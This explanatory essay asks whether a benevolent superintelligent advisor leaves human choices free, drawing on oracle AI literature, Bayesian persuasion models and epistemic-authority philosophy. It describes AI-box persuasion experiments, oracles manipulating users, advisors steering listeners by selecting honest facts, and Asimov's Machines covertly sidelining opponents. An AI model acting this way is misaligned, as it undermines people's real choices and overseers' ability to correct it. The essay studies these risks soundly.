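# Whether advice from a benevolent superintelligence leaves human choices free

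## Advisors that cannot act, and four meanings of a free choice

A superintelligent advisor is a hypothetical AI system that predicts, reasons and explains far better than any person, and whose only output is messages to people. Its advice can change the world only through what a listener (the person who receives the message and makes the choice) does. Researchers in AI safety have discussed such systems for well over a decade, usually under the older name *oracle*, meaning a system confined to answering questions. They wanted to use a very capable machine without handing power to it. An advisor seems to allow this, since a listener who dislikes the advice can always ignore it.

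It is less clear that the listener's choice then remains their own. This difficulty arises even if the advisor is truthful and benevolent, meaning that it aims at the listener's good and has no hidden interests of its own. Much of the early literature on oracles does not assume such an advisor, because it was mainly about containing systems whose aims could not be trusted.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

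The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems into four "castes", which Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world independently, possibly to pursue very long-range goals. A tool is a system that its makers did not design to pursue goals.

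The first three differ in how often a person gets to decide. A person decides before every act with an oracle and once per command with a genie, while a sovereign may need no further decision after someone switches it on. These are not sharp distinctions. Bostrom allows for a genie that describes what it will do before doing it, and a person who approves each preview is much like someone acting on an oracle's answers. He also thinks each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ mainly in how people control them, and very little in what they can ultimately do. He doesn't think it is obvious how to rank them by safety, partly because depending on a single human is dangerous.

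The idea of the tool comes mostly from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed about a system that would calculate what follows from various possible actions and report the result without acting on it. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) gave the idea its standard example, Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to use it, change the settings or discard it. Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent executes the action.

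Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of early AI safety work, had objected in the 2011 exchange that this separation is unstable. He argued that someone could turn the reports into actions just by connecting a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky replied that hooking up a car to Google Maps in this way was neither easy nor tempting. But a person who carries out every recommendation comes close to playing the same part as the master program.

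Karnofsky expected no trickery from a tool because it would have no motives, good or bad. In an older objection to this line of thought, which Grace quotes, the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that picking a good answer out of all possible responses already takes a powerful process aimed at a narrow target, so answering questions involves goals. Whoever is right about tools in general, a benevolent advisor has an aim concerning how the listener's life goes, so Karnofsky's reason for trusting Google Maps does not apply to it. It is closer to a kind of oracle he mentions only in passing, whose designers have given it a motivation to answer questions helpfully.

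### Why speech alone seemed to keep people in charge

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) gives the rationale for oracles, which is that they can influence the world only through their users. The fullest early treatment is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that oracles are probably safer than unconfined systems. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two reasons for building them. The first is that a system with access to factories would have countless physical ways to escape, and a box removes those, even if the system might still talk its way out. The second is that libertarians, communists, religious groups and utilitarians would disagree about which values make an autonomous AI safe, but could all agree that a safe oracle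 is one that stays confined and answers accurately. On this view, people still disagree about ends and still choose among them.

The argument from agreement works better for some questions than for others. Libertarians and communists could accept the same weather forecast, but they would be unlikely to accept the same advice about what to do with inherited land. A LessWrong page distinguishes predictors, which turn data into probabilities about future data, from question-answerers and from advisors in a narrow sense, which work out what people ought to do. (All three are advisors in the broad sense, since they affect the world only through their readers.) According to the page, building a narrow advisor is no easier than solving the whole problem of giving an AI human values.

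One proposal avoids this by letting each user supply the values. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a moral AI advisor, which the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2018, that would use superhuman information processing to work out what the user's own stated values imply.

Critics also doubted that people would stay content with systems that only talk. Karnofsky thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* contrasts this view with the reply of the essayist Gwern, who predicted that systems limited to computation in support of humans would be less intelligent and less efficient. This dispute is about whether advisors will last, and it leaves open what happens to the choices of people who use them.

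### Bad aims, and good aims

The older worry is that the advisor has bad aims. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* does not assume that the AI is benevolent, and treats persuasion as a confined system's most dangerous tool. It cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would each gain ten dollars by keeping him confined. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Five games with a human playing the AI are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they do count against the idea that a text channel is obviously harmless. Remedies for this worry mostly restrict what the system can say or change what it is rewarded for. One allows only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Another, the counterfactual oracle, rewards the system only for answers that nobody reads.

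Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists less dramatic failures of the same sort, including an oracle that manipulates its users into asking easy questions and one that makes the world simpler so that questions about it become easier to answer. Here too, the system aims for a good record of answers in a way that no longer serves the listener.

Even if all of these problems were solved, people could still become dependent on an oracle with no bad aims. The companion paper's abstract lists "simply becoming dependent" on the oracle as a danger, alongside traps and social engineering. *Advice from the Oracle* (2018), an essay on information retrieval, argues that people lose some control over their lives when a system chooses which information reaches them, even if they make the final decision themselves. Its test for a beneficial system is whether the system empowers the decisions people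 do make more than it disenfranchises them by deciding for them.

Grace raises a related point about the genie's preview. A conversation is too short to describe a whole future, so the machine has to summarise, and the person will probably notice a subtle but important detail only if the machine points it out. Grace had in mind a machine that has slightly misjudged human values, but one that has judged them correctly must also summarise, and the person depends just as much on what it includes.

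Good will does not determine how to make the selection, either, because two equally benevolent advisors could disagree about how hard to press a user. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that some superintelligent advisors might lean towards confirming what the user already believes, while others might press the user to question it, and that such design decisions could substantially affect what people decide.

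*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a small model in which both worries appear. A chess player receives suggestions from a stronger program that may be trying to help or to sabotage. One question the paper raises is whether the player should simply ignore the suggestions. Another, about good aims, is whether a friendly program would suggest only moves whose value the player can understand. A player who follows a baffling move learns the result by the end of the game and can play again, whereas a person who emigrates on good advice never finds out how life would have gone if they had stayed.

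In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) challenges the premise that the listener can always ignore what the system says. Oberman objects that this freedom applies to a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a whole relationship. Over that time, both the share of advice a person follows and what they want can drift, and neither change feels like a loss. Oberman's guarantees cover the worst case over everything an advisor might do, so they do not depend on the advisor being benevolent.

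### Ana and the farm

Ana's parents can no longer run the family farm. She can take it over, or accept a job abroad that she has wanted for years, in which case the family will sell the farm. She has until the end of the month to decide, and she asks an advisor for help.

The advisor knows Ana's history and has read the farm's accounts. It can foresee how she will respond to anything it might say, including how her reaction to a fact will depend on whether she hears it first or last. Its only aim is for her life to go well. It will not lie to her, it has no contact with her parents or the employer, and it cannot sign anything on her behalf. She can end the conversation whenever she likes.

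The advisor could give several honest and relevant replies. Ana would keep the farm after some of them and leave after others, and the advisor knows which are which before it begins. Saying nothing has a foreseeable result too. Confining the advisor to Ana's stated values, as Giubilini and Savulescu propose, would not help much. She has told it that she wants to do right by her parents and to do the work she trained for. Those values rule out some replies, but she has not ranked them, and more than one reply remains.

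### Four things "free" may mean

People who disagree about whether Ana chooses freely may be using the word differently. It has at least four meanings that matter here.

- Her options are open. The farm and the post are both really available to her, and nobody has blocked either or attached a penalty to it.
- She acts on her own reasons. What moves her is a consideration that she accepts as a reason for the choice, and would go on accepting if she saw how it came to move her.
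- Her efforts shape her life. How things turn out depends on her own thinking, skill and work, so that with less of these her life would go differently.
- She is under nobody's unchecked power. No one can settle her choice at will without having to answer for it, whether or not they ever use that ability. Philosophers call this non-domination.

Oberman gives formal counterparts to the first and the last. Without an advisor, a person's power is the set of futures that person can bring about, and one position is at least as powerful as another if its set contains the other's. Often neither set contains the other. For example, someone rich but housebound and someone poor but mobile each have possibilities that the other lacks. Once an advisor's messages affect what the person does, the set of futures depends partly on those messages, so Oberman measures what the person can still *guarantee*.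 This is the best result that the person's own policy secures when the advisor sends whichever messages would leave that person worst off. Oberman takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination (1997), on which another's arbitrary power over a person reduces that person's freedom even if no one exercises it. The worst case therefore includes messages that a benevolent advisor would never send, so the advisor's good intentions don't raise the guarantee. Oberman does count good intentions as a credit in a separate index of how much a person has lost over time.

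Small changes to Ana's case make each meaning fail while the other three hold. In one version, she never consults the advisor, and the employer abroad has run out of money and cancelled the post, but the letter telling her so hasn't arrived. She decides to keep the farm because she loves the place. The reason is her own, how well the farm does will depend on her work, and nobody is in a position to direct her, but only one option was open.

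Suppose now that the post is available again, and that her advisor must list the relevant facts in alphabetical order, a rule that inspectors enforce. The last item is the well that her grandfather dug. It stays in her mind, and she keeps the farm. In another language the order would have been different and she would have gone abroad, and she would be dismayed to learn this. Nobody steered her, both options were available, and what becomes of the farm is still up to her. But the alphabetical order tipped her decision, and she would not accept that as a reason.

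Ana's efforts can also stop making a difference to what she does. Suppose she keeps the farm for reasons she fully endorses, she could still take the post, and a farmers' cooperative can question and overturn anything the advisor recommends. Suppose also that the advice is so complete that it leaves nothing for her to judge. She will then sow the same seed on the same morning whether she studies the soil for ten years or never looks at it.

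In the last variation, the advisor can say anything but holds back. Ana asks it for the exchange rate and the date of the last frost, and neither answer affects her decision. She decides alone, for reasons she endorses, with both options open and a future that depends on what she puts into it. Yet the advisor could have led her to either choice with a few true sentences, and nobody could have held it accountable for them. That is enough to make her unfree if freedom is non-domination, but not if freedom only requires that she act on her own reasons.

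The original case shows only that Ana's options are open, since the advisor cannot interfere with the farm or the post. Whether her choice is free in the other senses depends on how the advisor picks among the honest replies it could give, and on what Ana or anyone else could do about how it picks.

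## How foreseeing the response lets an advisor select the outcome

Imagine that Ana's advisor draws up a table before it answers her. The left column lists every message it could send, and the right column lists what she would do after reading each one. If every entry on the right is "farm", the advisor has no influence over this decision. If some entries are "farm" and others are "abroad", the advisor picks an outcome whenever it picks a message. Ana still decides in the ordinary sense, because she reads the message, thinks it over, and accepts the job or turns it down. But when the advisor chooses which message to send, it already knows what she will decide after reading it.

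An advisor is steering when it chooses a message because of the result it foresees. If that choice then settles what happens, the advisor has de facto control, even though the person it advises formally makes the decision. The advisor could instead choose a message for other reasons, such as clarity, and would still know the result.

The advisor can also foresee the effects of silence and of a refusal to answer, and these can differ. If Ana never consults the advisor, she might gradually settle on the farm because her parents mention it every evening. If she asks and it replies that it would rather not influence her, she may leave because she concludes that it has bad news about the farm.

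### Petrov's breakfast

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, builds up to this situation in small steps in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, starting with a real event. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw early-warning satellites report that five nuclear missiles had been launched towards the Soviet Union. He disobeyed orders by not passing the report to higher command, which could easily have responded by starting a nuclear war.

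Armstrong then varies what other people know. In the first version, everything is over and we know what Petrov did. In the second he is still deciding, and in the third he has decided but we haven't heard the result. Armstrong sees no reason why Petrov's freedom should differ between these, since only the timing and other people's knowledge change. In the fourth, Petrov ate porridge that morning and would have decided the other way if he had eaten eggs. In the fifth, someone gave him the porridge to get that decision. In the sixth, a man with a gun forces him to keep quiet.

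The gunman narrows Petrov's options, and Petrov will almost certainly notice. It is harder to say what is wrong with choosing his breakfast deliberately. Petrov eats the same porridge as in the fourth version, reasons in the same way and reaches the same decision. Somebody always has to decide what he eats, and the only difference here is the server's purpose.

An AI butler that knows about the eggs and the porridge therefore has no neutral option. It can serve one or the other, or let Petrov go hungry, which will also have consequences. Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to keep the butler ignorant. He instead suggests a form of indifference, in which the butler knows how breakfast affects the decision but ignores this when choosing what to serve.

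Some readers of the essay doubted that the butler's foresight was so harmless. One compared the butler to someone who hands a child what looks like a water pistol but fires a chemical round. The child pulls the trigger freely, yet the person who supplied the weapon is responsible for the deaths. On this view, the better the butler's foresight, the less it can treat the effects of breakfast as an accident. Another reader suggested that the butler tell Petrov what the porridge will do, so that he can resist it if he wants to. This would help, but the butler can also foresee how Petrov will respond to the warning.

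### Counting the honest replies

The number of honest replies grows quickly. If the advisor has ten true and relevant facts, and Ana has the patience for three, the advisor can choose the first in ten ways, the second in nine and the third in eight. That makes 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible messages, none containing a false statement.

Now suppose each message has a 10% chance of being one that would lead Ana to go abroad. An advisor that wants her to go but cannot foresee her response sends one message and succeeds one time in ten. An advisor with perfect foresight looks for a message that works before it says anything, so it fails only if no message would work.

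How often the advisor fails depends on how the messages are related. If there are 20 messages and each independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that none works is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the advisor can send her abroad about 88% of the time. It is also almost certain to find a message among the 20 that keeps her at home. So in nearly nine cases out of ten, the advisor can bring about either outcome, and which one happens depends on what it wants.

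At the other extreme, the 20 messages could be fully correlated, so that either all of them work or none does. The chance that at least one works is then still 10%. This would be the case if Ana had already made up her mind, with a 10% chance that she had decided to go. Nothing the advisor said would change her decision, so foreseeing her response wouldn't help the advisor.

Most people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ana is set on the farm and no message will move her, and that otherwise each message independently has a 20% chance of working. Each message still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 20 works is now only 49%, and adding more messages can never raise it above 50%. Firm preferences limit steering in a way that a shorter list of facts does not, because a short list can still contain a message that works on someone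 undecided.

This limit holds only if the conversation does not change Ana's preferences. Oberman worries about long relationships with an advisor partly because they may change what a person wants. One reader of Armstrong's essay would suspect manipulation if a shopper ended up with blue shoes no matter which shoes they had wanted. An advisor with that much influence could also steer people who had already made up their minds.

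The calculation also depends on very accurate predictions. With the same 20 independent messages, an advisor that is right about any given message only 80% of the time succeeds only about 31% of the time, because most messages don't work and so most of those it expects to work are false alarms. With 99% accuracy, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A good human judge of character might do no better than 80% accuracy, which may be why people rarely think of a friend's honest advice as control.

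### Steering a listener who reasons perfectly

So far, we have assumed that Ana's decision can depend on which three facts she hears and in what order. A perfectly rational listener would ignore the order and allow for the advisor's reasons for choosing those three, so it might seem that an advisor could not steer such a listener with the truth.

*Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), showed that she could. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. "Bayesian" means that the listener understands how the information came about and updates her beliefs correctly. In the original example, a prosecutor wants to convict a defendant whether or not he is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict. The example therefore drops the assumption of benevolence. We will do the same for now and assume that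 Ana's advisor wants her to go abroad whether or not this would turn out well.

Ana will go only if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to succeed in the job. She starts at 30%. If the advisor tells her nothing, she stays. If it finds out for certain whether she would succeed and tells her, she goes 30% of the time.

The advisor can do better by choosing a less exact inquiry, such as a lenient aptitude test. The test passes everyone who would succeed in the job, and it also passes three in seven of those who would fail. The advisor tells Ana exactly how the test works and reports her result truthfully. Among 100 people in her position, the results would be:

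| Result | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If Ana passes, she is one of 60 people of whom 30 would succeed, so her chance of success is exactly 50% and she goes. If she fails, she knows that the job would be a mistake, and she stays. She therefore goes 60% of the time, twice as often as she would with complete information. This happens even though nobody has lied to her and she knows that the advisor chose the test to get her to leave. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the trick as pooling. In the courtroom version, the prosecutor groups some innocent defendants with the guilty, but few enough that the judge still wants to convict.

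No other test would make Ana more likely to go. The beliefs she might hold after seeing a result, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the belief she starts with. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility and show that it is the only restriction that rationality places on the advisor. If *g* is the probability that she goes, and she goes only when her belief is at least 0.5, then 0.5 × *g* cannot exceed her starting belief of 0.3, so *g* cannot exceed 0.6. In general, the highest probability that she goes is her starting belief divided by the minimum belief she needs to go.

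An advisor's favorable reports are credible only if it sometimes gives unfavorable ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) points out that if a prosecutor claimed guilt in every case, a judge who knew this would learn nothing from the claim and would acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them, which makes him more believable to the rest. An advisor's record of candidly discouraging people is therefore weak evidence that it isn't steering them.

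Ana is no worse off on average than if she had never asked. Without advice she stays, which is the right choice for 70 of the 100 people. With the test, 30 rightly go, 40 rightly stay, and 30 go and fail, so 70 still choose correctly. The test changes her decision in 60% of cases without making it more likely to be right. A complete answer would have made all 100 choices correct, but the advisor gives up those 30 extra correct choices to get more people to go.

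### Commitment, and how it differs from cheap talk

The 60% result requires the advisor to commit to a test before seeing the outcome, Ana to know which test it chose, and the advisor to report whatever comes out. Kamenica and Gentzkow think such commitment is realistic where the law requires it, as when American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone.

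A superintelligent advisor may already know whether Ana would succeed, and so have no need to run a test and wait for the result. The same model still applies if the advisor knows everything and commits to a rule for disclosing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that adopt coarse grades as an example. The advisor could similarly publish a rule for which cases it will call "promising".

If the advisor cannot commit, the result may be very different. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what economists now call cheap talk, in which an informed sender can send any message without penalty. In equilibrium, the sender gives only a rough report, stating which of several ranges the truth lies in. An advisor that wants Ana to leave in every case cannot convey even that much. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) works out the courtroom version,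 in which the judge ignores everything the prosecutor says and always acquits, and Ana would likewise ignore the advisor and never leave.

Ana's advisor is truthful, so it falls between these models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from "verifiable disclosure", in which a sender may withhold information but may not lie. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) prove that a sender of this kind can still do as well as one with full commitment, even though it could run several tests in private and show only the best result. They assume that the sender can always run at least one test, and that the listener has some response that the sender never prefers, whatever the truth, to the ones it is trying to get. The second condition always holds if the sender wants the same thing regardless of the facts.

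In their example, a customer starts out 50% confident in a product and needs to be 75% confident to buy it. The seller repeats one test as often as it can and shows a single result, a favourable one if it has any. The customer doesn't know how many tests were run, but knows that the seller is selecting and discounts the result, so the seller uses a stricter test to compensate. If the seller has a 50% chance of being able to run another test after each one, a favourable result must justify 83% confidence at face value, which the customer lowers to 75%. The seller makes the sale two-thirds of the time, just as it would with full commitment.

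So the listener's suspicion changes which evidence the advisor presents, without necessarily changing how often the advisor gets its way. Being rational gives the listener some protection. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender in their model does at least as well as it would under any other rules of communication, so 60% is the most any advisor could achieve with a rational Ana who starts at 30% and requires 50%. The advisor that chose among 20 orderings and selections of facts could reach 88% because Ana reacted to things a rational listener would have ignored.

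### When the advisor wants what Ana wants

A benevolent advisor has no reason to use the lenient test. It only wants Ana to make the right choice, and it does best when she is certain one way or the other, so it tells her everything it knows. The 30 who would succeed go, and the 70 who would fail stay. Commitment isn't necessary, because a listener can believe someone who has nothing to gain by misleading her. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk state the general result that, with common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. When interests are directly opposed, talk is no more informative than babbling.

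However, a benevolent advisor may not want what Ana wants, because it may think her rule for deciding doesn't serve her good. She has decided to go only if she is likely to succeed in the job. The advisor might foresee that even failing abroad would leave her happier than staying on the farm. It would then want her to go in every case, for her own sake, and would be in the prosecutor's position. With the lenient test, she would go 60% of the time.

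Small disagreements may do no harm. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who decides how informative a study to commission for a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the policy that is best for society and some fixed policy that suits his employer. He does best to commission a study that reveals everything if the best policy for society has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. It makes no difference how extreme the employer's policy is. The exact cut-off comes from the simple payoffs in this example. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found cases in which closer agreement leads to less information, because the sender needs less of it to get the desired response.

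These models give the listener fixed preferences, so her choice is settled once she knows the facts. In the original case, however, Ana has not yet ranked her preferences. Even an advisor that told her everything would have to present some facts first, and which ones came first could affect her ranking.

### Disobedience that the advisor has allowed for

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is about why ignoring an advisor's recommendations might not stop it from selecting the outcome. In 2052, four giant computers called the Machines direct the world's economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, has noticed some minor failures. World Steel is overproducing, a Mexican canal is two months behind schedule, and output has fallen at a Spanish mercury mine. The Machines cannot force anyone to obey, and Byerley suspects that members of the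 Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and others who resent the Machines, are ignoring instructions.

The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience doesn't work either. Whenever an executive departs from an instruction, the Machine uses that as data for the next problem. It learns how far he tends to depart and in which direction, and adjusts its later instructions so that his disobedience produces the right result. If a manager always produced 10% less steel than the Machine asked for, it would get 1,000 tonnes by asking for 1,111.

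Calvin thinks that the Machines have caused the failures that worry Byerley. They work for the good of humanity as a whole, and humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they are gently removing their opponents from positions of influence. One man loses his factory and gets another job. The Machines will not explain this, she thinks, because the explanation would itself make people unhappy. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future, she replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war.

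Asimov's Machines are benevolent but not truthful, and they have much more power over the economy than Ana's advisor has over anything. A truthful advisor could not give Ana a false figure to offset her habit of discounting what it tells her, but it could still allow for the habit. If it knows she distrusts enthusiasm, and it wants her to leave, it can describe the farm's real merits a little too warmly for her taste. A ban on lying removes some rows from the table, but the responses predicted in the remaining rows already account for her resistance.

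The advisor can compensate for Ana's resistance only if that resistance follows a pattern. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the advice, and the advisor could not foresee the toss, the advisor could only change the odds of each outcome. If she ignored the content of every message, all the entries in the table would be the same and the advisor would have no influence, but she would also get no benefit from asking.

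### Where foresight runs out

*Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a forum post whose author admits to being confused about the question, states the worry in its most extreme form. If a system understands people well enough to bring about whatever it wants, their choices are already determined and their sense of control is an illusion. One reply appeals to chaos theory. Tiny differences in a chaotic system's starting conditions grow until nobody can predict the result, and the reply suggests that some problems of coordinating large numbers of people may be beyond any finite intelligence.

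This is more reassuring about politics than about Ana. To select her decision, the advisor has to foresee how one person it knows well will react to a message within a few weeks. Whether the farm will be thriving in twenty years depends on the weather, crop prices and many people the advisor has never met. The advisor might therefore be able to determine which life she chooses without being able to predict how either would turn out.

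Other sources of information limit the advisor more in practice. The lenient test leaves Ana exactly balanced between going and staying, so the slightest bad news afterwards will keep her at home. A phone call to someone who used to work for the employer might be enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about their judge, who would gain from gathering even a little evidence of her own after hearing the prosecutor's. An advisor that expects such a call has to make Ana more confident than she would otherwise need to be to go, and by the formula for the highest probability, she will then go less often. An advisor that can also predict what the former employee will say doesn't have this problem.

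Private knowledge has a similar effect. If Ana knows something that the advisor doesn't, her response is partly random from its point of view. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to require a 50% or a 60% chance of success. Its best plan is a test strict enough to satisfy her in either case, and the probability that she goes falls from 60% to 50%. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) calls perfect knowledge of the listener's preferences one of the model's fundamental assumptions, and argues that the sender might lack it in almost all applications.

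The advisor may also be unsure what Ana believes to begin with. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a sender who has to infer this from how other people have behaved and prepares for the worst case that fits the evidence. If the advisor knew only that Ana's starting belief lay between 20% and 30%, it would design the test for 20% and be guaranteed only a 40% chance that she goes. A human salesman would have large gaps like these in his knowledge of Ana. Her advisor has fewer, and each thing she tells it to get better advice reduces them further.

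## Why it becomes unreasonable to overrule a better judge

An advisor can also gain control without steering anyone. Suppose Ana's advisor answers her questions without considering what she will do with the answers. It tells her what it believes to be true, as clearly as it can. Ana may reject any answer, but she generally does worse when she rejects one. Once she notices this, she has good reason to stop rejecting them. The advisor's answers then determine what happens, although it never tried to bring that about.

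Take questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the farm will still make a profit in five years. Suppose that Ana is right 70% of the time and the advisor 99% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 such questions, the results would be:

| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana right | 693 | 7 |
| Ana wrong | 297 | 3 |

Ana and the advisor disagree on 304 questions, and the advisor is right on 297 of them, or about 98%. If Ana overrules it every time they disagree, she gets 700 answers right, the same as she would alone. If she always defers to it, she gets 990 right. If she overrules it in just one disagreement in ten, picked at random, she gets on average 29 fewer right than if she always deferred.

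Whether the errors are independent hardly matters. Even if the advisor were wrong only on questions that Ana got right, it would still be right in 300 of 310 disagreements. The gap in accuracy matters much more. An advisor that was right 75% of the time would be right in only about 56% of its disagreements with Ana, and she could reasonably trust her own judgment whenever she felt sure.

Feeling certain is not enough reason for Ana to overrule the better advisor. Suppose she feels certain in all seven cases where she is right and the advisor is wrong, but also in one in twenty of the cases where the advisor is right and she is wrong. Acting on her certainty would then prevent seven mistakes and add about 15. To break even, she could feel certain in no more than one in 42 of the cases where the advisor is right and she is wrong.

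An advisor has epistemic dominance when its judgment is so much better than the listener's that the listener can neither check its advice nor expect to do better by overruling it. The listener can still reject the advice, but no longer has a good reason to.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers worked out much of this reasoning for human authorities. In *The Morality of Freedom*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone usually has authority over you because you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. He called this the normal justification thesis. Raz also held that a directive preempts your reasons for acting differently, so it replaces them instead of being weighed against them. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree in advance to treat the decision this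 way, and arbitration would be pointless if they didn't.

Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces all my other reasons on the matter, though I don't forget them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, reports that Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry, but she does not weigh this against the law.

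The main argument for preemption is about track records. In Raz's version, which Lackey quotes, he first makes up his own mind and then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight. His error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight changes his mind, but stays as high as before where he still disagrees. He can therefore match the authority only by letting its judgment replace his own altogether.

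Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time. They do worse because they keep trying to predict the red flashes.

Some people who accept preemption don't think Raz's thesis explains it. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) agrees that authorities give preemptive reasons for belief, but argues that Zagzebski ignores important differences between political and epistemic authority. For Ana, the track record matters more than the theory behind preemption.

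### Weighing the advice

Several critics argue that people should weigh what an authority tells them together with everything else they know. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, imagines a hiker whose guide, a botanist, identifies some flowers as Bavarian gentians. If the hiker has also read about gentians, it would be odd to stop relying on that reading because the botanist agrees with it. The two reasons together support the belief better than either does alone, and the reading would still count if the botanist turned out to be a fraud. Ana's figures show the same benefit. When she and the advisor agree, they are right 693 times out of 696, or 99.6% of the time, slightly better than the advisor's 99% overall.

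Dormandy does not think the same holds when they disagree. She argues that a layperson's reasons against a true authority's view have no force, because the authority has presumably already considered them. She makes an exception for small gaps in reliability. If an authority is right 70% of the time and you are right 60% of the time, and you are anxious to avoid false beliefs, it may be best to believe neither. If your errors are independent, the authority would be right in about 61% of your disagreements. Ana could also suspend belief, but at the end of the month she will have to decide what to do about the farm.

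Lackey goes further and argues that we should always treat an expert's word as evidence to weigh. Her example is a churchgoer who regards a pastor as a moral authority and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows about women, the churchgoer has nothing left that could make the claim seem outrageous. Lackey prefers the model of a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides. Jurors would be largely unnecessary if they had to accept what an expert told them.

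This is a good objection to preemption, but it does little to restore Ana's veto. Lackey herself points out that giving the authority's word enough weight to win every time would produce the same results as preemption. Correct weighing has that effect here. Ana's own judgment favours her answer by 7 to 3, and the advisor's counts against it by 99 to 1, so the combined odds for her answer are 7 to 297. After considering all her reasons, she reaches the same conclusion as if she had simply obeyed. Weighing would favour her answer only if she was rightly more than 99% sure of it before she asked.

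Lackey also suggests rules that would do better than complete obedience, such as following an authority unless what it says is highly doubtful. This works well for ordinary mistakes, such as Zagzebski's own example of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. But *Preemptive Authority* points out that some outrageous expert judgments are true, so outrageousness alone is not a reason to reject them. This problem probably grows the further ahead the expert is. According to *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, perfect play in chess endgames can look foreign and even weird to people. A player who rejected every absurd-looking suggestion would avoid some blunders but also miss some of the best moves.

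Others want authorities to do something different. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see where their own reasons belong and so improves their understanding of the subject. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) contrasts this with the "Hobbesian" approach of replacing their reasons. Jäger also warns that too great a distance between authority and layperson can stop the layperson from benefiting. If a Socratic advisor succeeds with Ana, she will see for herself why its answer is right and have no wish to overrule it. If the subject is beyond her, she is back to winning 7 disagreements out of 304. (How far explanations can help is a separate question, which comes up later with other ways of opening advice to challenge.)

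### Lange's four reasons to withhold deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems. He thinks the objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human experts, because its reasoning is opaque and it shows no hesitation that might warn people of a mistake. On his "total evidence" account, an AI system's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. The user should defer by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

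- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange has in mind systems such as medical image analysers, and he thinks few current systems deserve even default deference. A superintelligent advisor is a harder case than the ones he discusses.

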